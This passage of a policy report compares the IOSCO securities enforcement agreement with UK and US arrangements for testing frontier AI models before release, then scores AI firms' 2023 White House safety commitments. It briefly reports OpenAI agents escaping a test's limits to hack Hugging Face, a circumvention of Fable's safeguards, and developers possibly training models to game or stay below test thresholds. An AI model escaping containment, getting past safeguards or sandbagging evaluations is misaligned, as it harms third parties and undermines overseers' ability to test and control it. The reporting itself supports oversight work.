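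A regulator must not refuse to help because the conduct would have been legal in its own country. Signatories also declare that no domestic secrecy law should prevent them from collecting or handing over these records.

### Screening before signature

An American agency can sign an MOU without showing that it has the power to do what it promises. IOSCO checks for that power before a regulator can sign. The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that grant each power. For example, it must show which laws require firms to keep trading records and for how long, since it cannot share records that firms were not required to keep.

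One of seven verification teams, staffed by other regulators, compares the applicant's answers with the laws and reports to a screening group, which makes a recommendation. The chairs of IOSCO's board, its emerging markets committee and the Monitoring Group (which includes all signatories) then decide. A rejected applicant can ask the board to review the decision.

The teams that review applications check only legal powers. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that team members are not experts in interpreting their laws, so much depends on the applicant's own explanation. The questionnaire also does not cover staff or budgets, which many of the US government's chief AI officers lacked.

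A regulator without the necessary powers cannot sign, but IOSCO tells it which ones it lacks. If it commits to seeking them, IOSCO adds it to a second list, Appendix B. It can reapply once the law has changed, and the teams then check again. South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to become full signatories, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight*.

Many applicants needed this second route. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reported that 67 jurisdictions had qualified, while 43 more had gone through screening but still had legal obstacles to remove. Without the screening, those 43 could have signed an agreement they had no power to carry out in full.

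### Requests, refusals and complaints

The regulator that wants help writes to a named contact office. It describes the facts, explains why it needs the evidence and lists the laws that someone may have broken. In urgent cases it can telephone first. The other regulator collects the evidence under its own country's procedures, and may let foreign officials attend interviews if local law allows. The requesting regulator may use what it receives for the case and related proceedings, including criminal prosecutions, but needs consent to use it for other purposes.

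A regulator may refuse a request that would make it break domestic law or that does not follow the MMoU's rules. It may also refuse if its own country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has already punished them, unless the foreign case could lead to a different kind of penalty. Finally, it may refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", which the MMoU does not define and which could justify many refusals. A regulator that refuses must give its reasons and discuss them with the regulator that asked.

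The MMoU sets no deadline for replies, though the standard request form has a space for the date by which the sender would like an answer.

A signatory that thinks another has become unwilling or unable to help can complain to the Monitoring Group. The group may recommend extra time to comply, a full peer review, public notice of non-compliance, suspension or expulsion. The three chairs who decide on applications also make the final decision on these complaints, after giving the accused regulator a chance to respond. That regulator can ask the board to review an expulsion.

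This gives IOSCO a sanction that the American food agencies and the FBI and ATF lacked. But a regulator may hesitate to accuse a partner whose help it will need later. The original procedure also had no timetable. IOSCO's 2024 annual report describes a new Compliance Handbook, in force since that October, which sets timeframes and creates a small group to make the first decision on each case.

### Growth in signatories and requests

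Eight regulators signed the agreement in its first year. There were 86 signatories in May 2012, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, and 130 by the end of 2024. IOSCO's work programme for 2026 gives the number as 131. Belize was the latest to join, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), but it is unclear whether the 131 includes Belize.

At the end of 2024, IOSCO counted seven of its 129 ordinary members, which are mostly national regulators, as non-signatories. Six of the seven were on the Appendix B list. IOSCO also reported that 125 ordinary members had signed, which would leave only four non-signatories, so it must have counted the two groups differently.

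Signatories exchanged information 56 times in 2003, 526 times in 2006 and 5,532 times in 2021. Part of this growth reflects the larger membership. The eight signatories in 2003 formed only 28 pairs, and the number of possible pairs has since grown about 300-fold, while yearly exchanges have grown about 100-fold. The resulting fall in exchanges per pair does not indicate weaker cooperation, because many of the later signatories regulate small markets.

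The most recent figures are hard to compare. IOSCO's *Annual Report* for 2023 gives 6,176 requests under the MMoU and another 1,438 exchanges under an enhanced version. The report for 2024 gives a single figure of 6,359, which appears to include both agreements. If so, use fell by about 16 per cent in a year, but if the figure covers only the original MMoU, use rose by 3 per cent.

### Pressure on members that had not signed

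In 2005 IOSCO made signing the agreement a condition of ordinary membership for regulators with primary responsibility for their markets. Some members still had not signed seven years later, and in May 2012 IOSCO adopted a resolution to address this. *IOSCO Marks 10th Anniversary of Multilateral MOU by Carrot and Stick Approach* (Zagaris, 2012) describes the resolution as offering both encouragement and penalties.

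Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation* reports that the penalties limited non-signatories' nominations for IOSCO leadership posts, their place on policy committees and their voting. At that point, 97 of 125 eligible members had signed. According to Global Custodian, 23 members had formally committed to seeking the legal changes they needed.

Most of the remaining members therefore seem to have been held back more by a lack of legal powers than by unwillingness. A regulator cannot pass a law, but it can tell its finance minister that the country is about to lose influence over international standards. IOSCO suggests that regulators also use the screening results to make the case for legal changes, since the results show legislators exactly what they would need to change.

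Nobody can say how many countries changed their laws because of the penalties. The number of signatories was already rising before 2012 and kept rising afterwards. Investment Executive's *IOSCO fight against financial misconduct gains another ally* reported that Indonesia became the hundredth signatory.

### The enhanced version of 2017

By 2017 investigators often needed evidence that the original agreement did not specifically cover, so IOSCO created an enhanced MMoU. *IOSCO EMMOU*, from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, explains that under the enhanced agreement regulators can also obtain audit working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise each other on freezing assets.

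Members have been slower to sign this version. Three regulators joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). That made 30 after eight years, less than a quarter of the number that signed the original. IOSCO set up a working group to find out why applications were arriving more slowly than expected, and credits this work with a recent increase.

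IOSCO is behind both agreements and neither is binding, so the difference in uptake must have other causes. One is probably that the enhanced version requires more legal powers, some of them intrusive, which legislators may be reluctant to grant. Members also have less to lose by waiting, because they can meet IOSCO's expectations by signing either version, and the original will remain in effect as long as any signatory wants to use it.

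### Why regulators answer requests

A regulator has a reason to answer requests for evidence because it may later need to send its own. In its 2017/18 financial year, Hong Kong's regulator received 136 requests for help with enforcement and made 104, according to IFLR's *Best practice for IOSCO cooperation standards*. IOSCO tells applicants that many jurisdictions consider whether a foreign regulator is cooperative before deciding to help it. FDA had no such incentive, since the fisheries service reportedly sent it inspection results without getting any back.

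Reciprocity works less well when requests flow mostly one way. A small financial centre may hold records that many foreign investigators want, but rarely need evidence from them. Such a country may care more about losing business because of a bad reputation. In Hong Kong, according to Global Custodian, the regulator expects a foreign company that wants a stock exchange listing to come from a jurisdiction with reasonable arrangements for regulatory cooperation. A country that won't share evidence can therefore make it harder for its own companies to list abroad.

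It also helps that someone is waiting for each reply. An investigator who asked for bank records knows whether they have arrived, whereas an FDA inspector could not tell which sanitation reports USDA had failed to send. The MMoU also asks signatories to volunteer useful information without a request. This part of the system may be weaker because the recipient cannot tell what is missing. In 2024 the screening group wrote guidance on good practice in unsolicited assistance, though IOSCO does not report how often members provide such assistance.

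IOSCO's yearly statistics probably add less pressure. They show which jurisdictions use the agreement most, but a regulator could send hundreds of requests and still be slow to answer those it receives.

### Delays, privacy law and missing figures

Concerned about slow replies, IOSCO covered response times in a 2023 training workshop and wrote guidance on timely sharing in 2024. But the accounts of the MMoU in its 2023 and 2024 annual reports do not include the average reply time, how many requests regulators refused, how many complaints they made or whether IOSCO penalised anyone. Signatories must keep individual requests confidential, which protects investigations but also prevents outsiders from working out these figures themselves.

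The number of requests therefore shows that regulators use the agreement, but not that the evidence arrived in time or helped to prove a case. For most of the American food-safety agreements, no one could show even that they were used.

Changes in domestic law can also make it harder for a regulator that passed the screening years ago to share evidence. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018 and restricted transfers of personal data to other countries. IOSCO and European authorities negotiated an arrangement with the safeguards the regulation requires, which opened for signature in 2019. By the end of 2024, 30 regulators in the European Economic Area had signed it, but only 33 had elsewhere, where the MMoU has about 100 signatories. Some of those signatories may have other lawful ways to receive the data.

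Cooperation is also less developed in newer markets. In October 2025 an IOSCO review of crypto-asset regulation found that authorities made relatively little use of existing channels for sharing information across borders. Many countries were still writing their rules for these markets.

### Evidence on enforcement

Since countries joined the MMoU at different times, researchers can compare those that had signed with those that had not yet done so. Silvers, in *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators*, used these staggered dates to study the effects of cooperation. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

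effect = change in countries that signed − change over the same period in countries that had not

As an invented example, if American cases involving firms from the first group rose from two to five a year, the increase would be three. If those involving firms from the second group rose from two to three, the increase would be one. The estimated effect is the difference between these increases, or two extra cases a year. Subtracting the second increase removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in cross-border fraud.

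*The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes* (Silvers, 2018) reports results consistent with the MMoU having increased the SEC's ability to pursue cross-border cases. It also reports signs that stronger enforcement improved companies' financial reporting. This is better evidence that an agreement made a difference than exists for the food-safety agreements or the bomb memoranda, for which nobody made a comparable estimate.

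The main weakness is that countries did not join at random. A government that gives its regulator new powers so that it can sign may also be strengthening financial regulation in other ways, so some of the measured effect may come from those reforms rather than the MMoU. But if the government made those reforms because it wanted to sign, the MMoU is partly responsible for their effects. The SEC is also an unusually active enforcer with many foreign companies on its markets, so the results may not hold for smaller regulators.

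Studies of investment point the same way. *Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) examines foreign companies that also list their shares in the United States, where the MMoU made it easier for the SEC to oversee them. It estimates that foreign investment in such companies from signatory countries rose by $110 billion relative to a comparison group. Silvers (2021) linked a wider set of agreements between regulators to an 11 per cent increase in cross-border investment. Investors may have trusted these markets more because they expected better enforcement, but investment is only indirect evidence that enforcement improved. Silvers, a former SEC economist, worked on all of these studies, so they are not independent of one another.

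## Agreements to test AI models before release

A securities regulator can usually order a local broker to hand over records that a foreign regulator has requested. The government institutes that test AI models cannot compel frontier developers in this way. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, so an agreement between two institutes does not by itself give either of them a model to test.

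Most of these agreements involve a British or American institute. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

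Both institutes do pre-deployment testing, which means they evaluate a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives the testers access to a late version, often with some safeguards switched off so they can see more of what it can do. The testers might have the model try to break into a simulated company network, or try to trick the version with safeguards on into helping with a biological weapon. They report what they find, but neither institute can stop a release, so the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

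### What governments promised each other

| Agreement | What the signatories said they would do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | Develop common tests, share information, jointly test at least one publicly available model and explore exchanges of staff | The institutes jointly tested two models before release in late 2024 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Work towards a shared science of AI safety, possibly by sharing information about models and creating tests together | Governments launched an international network of institutes in November 2024 |
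| International network, November 2024 | Cooperate on research, testing and guidance | Members ran three joint exercises by mid-2025 |

The British and American institutes did more joint testing than they had promised. They had committed to testing one model that was already public, but by the end of 2024 they had tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had agreed, separately from the memorandum, to give the American institute access, and both also worked with the British one. The institutes would probably have tested the same models without the memorandum, which mainly gave them a reason to compare methods and publish their results together.

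The Seoul Statement is hard to break because its signatories, ten countries and the European Union, promised so little. They listed steps they might take and set no dates. The statement's clearest result is the network, whose ten founding members included Kenya, a country that had not signed it.

In the network's first exercise, several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and learned that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered performance in ten languages and the testing of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These comparisons are useful because a Japanese official can't make much use of a British test result without knowing how the testers got it. But members didn't need a company's permission to test a public model, so the first exercise does not show that the network could obtain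 an unreleased one. Screening the institutes' legal powers before they signed, as the securities regulators do, would have made it clear that they had no power to obtain models.

All three bodies later dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, explained the British change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the American change to the administration's wish to emphasise innovation over safety.

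None of this breached the 2024 agreements, which let each government decide what its institute was for. The institutes' work also still overlaps considerably, because both test for national security risks. Still, in July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the institutes "technically" had a UK–US memorandum. It reported that AISI appeared to be better than CAISI at the research and testing the memorandum covers.

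### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The notice does not specify which terms changed.

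The models that developers provide for testing frequently have reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and further assessment after release.

But the notice doesn't specify how early a company must hand over a model, which models the agreement covers, how long the testers get, or whether the company must respond to their findings. An outsider would need these details to judge whether a company had kept its word. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

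CAISI's best-known measure of its own work is that it has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The figure is CAISI's own, and the notice does not break it down by company, by date or by whether the test came before release. About 20 months had passed since the agreements of August 2024, which gives an average of:

40 ÷ 20 = 2 evaluations a month

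That is plausible for a small office, but a quick check of one skill and a long study of a whole model might each count as one evaluation. CAISI's total also doesn't show which developers, if any, failed to hand over their models in good time. By contrast, the carmakers that promised automatic braking published a percentage for each company every year, so anyone could see which were behind.

The notice also gives little information about what the tests achieved. CAISI says the agreements help drive voluntary product improvements, but the notice gives no examples. Transformer reported that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since a company could not publish findings from classified tests.

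### What AISI does with its access

AISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. More is publicly known about how it uses the access they give it than about the terms of the agreements. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use.

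Ministers had already used the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), published on 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. The letter warned business leaders that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyberattacks than earlier ones. AISI's access to the model had therefore quickly changed what the government told the public, although the letter doesn't show that businesses improved their defences.

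AISI's influence comes mostly from its position inside government. It has no direct regulatory powers, but it advises regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government by describing AISI's scientific research into serious risks.

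Some members of Parliament doubt that voluntary arrangements are enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models well enough before release.

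### The American testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another voluntary way for the government to get early access to AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure.

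The framework is narrower than CAISI's agreements because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The framework also complicates CAISI's role. In May NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary contact in the US government for testing, but a month later the order gave the NSA's director the final decision on which models the framework covers.

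The federation mainly objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake, and that trusted partners are chosen without public criteria, although a company on the list gets the most advanced models before its competitors do. It suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Outside checks would take time and money, but these centres already work for the agencies concerned and have secure facilities.

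There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, or to stay just below the threshold, and a detailed test of hacking skills might help attackers. The reasons for keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret are less clear.

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders have had little chance to check this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had declined to produce key documents. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government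 in September.

### Export controls and "voluntary" access

The government can do more than ask developers to cooperate. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that other public models had similar weaknesses.

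The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added safeguards and, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, had offered the government expanded early access to models that could affect national security. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says that the department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. If that is accurate, Anthropic's promise of early access differs from an ordinary memorandum because the government can punish the company for breaking it.

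*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The voluntary framework does not include such an approval step. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

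Developers therefore had two reasons to cooperate with American testers by the summer of 2026. The tests might reveal problems the developers had missed, and refusing might bring back the export controls. Only the first was a reason to cooperate with AISI, since the UK had no comparable power over American companies.

### The dispute over British access

Officials in London worried about losing access to AI models before they lost any. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of that risk, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

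On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. AISI did not get access, the first time it had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation.

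AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the problem in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he also noted that AISI still had access to other leading models. AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in the same week as Mythos 5.1.

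On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request AISI's second blow that month.

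A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a serious reason, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government software, each additional organisation that has it is another place it could leak from.

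The official's account is harder to reconcile with the fact that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only three weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with that model first, which would have let AISI test it without breaking the policy. Or the White House may have made its request after that test, or applied it to Anthropic before OpenAI. Nobody has published the request, so it is unclear whether it was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

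Testing in sequence can leave AISI no time to test a model before release, even if nobody intends it. This would happen if the American review took the full 30 days and the developer released the model on day 31. AISI could still test the public version, but users would already be exposed to any serious flaw it found.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the newspaper's report that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

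Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The Indian Express reported that Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

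Better evidence came later, when AISI published an evaluation of how well GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a simulated company network, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its results. OpenAI said AISI had tested a version of the model before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, so British testers did have early access to a major American model after the dispute. This does not establish whether Anthropic ever gave AISI Mythos 5.1.

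The dispute involved nearly every arrangement described above, and none of them gave the UK a way to insist on access.

| Arrangement | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum | Let the two institutes share research and compare tests | Bind the White House, or oblige a company to provide a model |
| Seoul Statement and the network | Bring institutes together to agree on methods | Give any member a right to another country's models |
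| CAISI's agreements | Give American testers models before release | Secure anything for AISI |
| AISI's agreements | Give AISI a model when its developer was willing | Prevent the developer from putting its own government's wishes first |
| Framework of June 2026 | Give the US government up to 30 days with a model | Guarantee time for foreign testers afterwards |

The memorandum was also weak because it was an agreement with the Commerce Department, while the request came from a White House office that had not signed it. Only the president had authority over both, and no one in London had equivalent authority. A securities regulator that stops cooperating must give reasons, and its partner can complain to a committee of other regulators. The British government had to lobby instead. It seems to have succeeded within 17 days of Politico's report, but a later White House request could undo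 the decision it won about access in October 2026.

### Staff, money and independence

CAISI also had difficulties during the dispute. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), published on 8 November, reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In July, Transformer had put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. By either ratio, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than the United Kingdom on testing their models.

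The difference is likely to grow. On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that week's exchange rate, the new money alone equals about 16 years of CAISI's budget:

£120 million × 1.34 ≈ $161 million

Even if AISI spreads it over four years, the extra $40 million a year would be four times what CAISI gets in total.

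Testing is also becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result. If an agent books a flight, for example, the tester checks whether the booking is right. But the agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, which the tester can find only by examining every step. There is still no standard process for doing this.

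CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Similarly, most chief AI officers in federal agencies already had another senior post. A part-time director can keep the tests going, but will find it harder to defend the centre's budget or argue with the White House over access for an ally.

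In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. CAISI can still pass its findings to developers and other agencies, but outsiders can no longer see whether a company released a model despite a bad result.

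AISI is better placed, but its independence is also limited. It depends on American companies for nearly everything it most needs to test. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the British government credits to use their models, alongside its plans for a biosecurity laboratory. That gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies. AISI has not always been quick to answer to Parliament. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee's July request to meet AISI had not been confirmed until September.

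Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. He argued that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

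Others think the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independence had not brought CAISI much influence. Transformer reports that it played only a minor part in the decision to impose export controls on Mythos and Fable, although its staff appear to have tested the model days earlier and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. The decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Under the 2023 order on AI, the federal agencies that the White House supervised most closely were most likely to publish their compliance plans.

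But writing a compliance plan is different from telling the White House that a model it wants released is dangerous. The centre's staff can be useful then only if they are free to report an unwelcome result. An informal reporting line does not protect staff who report one, and it does not increase the centre's budget.

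## AI developers' commitments of 2023 and 2024

Frontier developers have promised more than access for government testers. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations promised to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will handle the most severe risks of its models. Researchers have since scored individual companies on both sets of promises.

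### The commitments to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments for AI developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

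| Commitment | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and from insiders |
| Reports from outsiders | Offer rewards to people who find and report flaws |
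| Marking AI content | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images |
| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models |
| Research on social risks | Prioritise research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

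Some promises were specific enough for an auditor to check, such as the companies' promise to give access to unreleased model weights only to staff whose jobs required it. Others were very loose, like a promise to "commit generally" to empowering safety teams and protecting children.

The July commitments that mentioned particular models were also limited to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company could release a weaker model without breaking them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

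The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's rescission of the 2023 executive order on AI did not cancel the commitments, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

### The scores of 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did their own monitoring in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which is separate from the study of federal agencies' AI plans. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the White House text. They then looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

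Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent) and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team. The initial disagreement was high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute it partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

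The companies' average score was 92 per cent for marking AI content and 64 per cent for public reporting, but only about a third for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

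The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum gives its members a channel for sharing information, which earned them points directly. But the members are also some of the largest or most specialised AI companies, so membership may explain little of the rest of their lead.

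### How the researchers scored the security of weights

The commitment on model weights had the lowest average score. The researchers judged it on three indicators, each worth one point: whether a company described security measures for the weights themselves (general cloud security didn't count), had a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted access to the weights to staff who needed it.

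| Company | Security for weights | Insider-threat programme | Restricted access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| Ten others | No | No | No | 0% |

A company's score could depend on small differences in wording. Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specify that these tools restricted access to model weights, so it did not earn the third point. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but the researchers found no clear sign that it applied such a programme to its own AI.

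Palantir got all three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not build frontier models and had no such weights to protect. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, and the difference between them matches Palantir's three points. The lower figure counts Palantir as zero, and the higher one includes its default points:

8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17 per cent

11 ÷ 48 ≈ 23 per cent

### What the scores can show

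A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that they covered misuse, social risks and national security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

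Other companies scored points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks for marking such content. This accounts for 32 of the 256 points that companies earned, and Palantir's default points on weights for another three. If those 35 points are left out, along with the indicators they came from, the overall score falls slightly:

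(256 − 35) ÷ (480 − 35) ≈ 50 per cent

The correction matters more for individual companies. Palantir's score was 47 per cent, and half of its points came from these defaults.

The researchers also scored generously where the text was vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect.

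None of these scores measures how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, since nobody recorded what the companies would have done without them. Salesforce, for example, earned its point for protecting children through a task force that, according to the evidence, dates from 2019, four years before it signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

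They recommend that, six months after making such promises, companies report what they have done, partly to show what has changed. They also want governments to write more precise commitments and tailor them to what each company does. A company that mainly builds applications on other developers' models could then promise something useful about those applications.

### The Seoul commitments

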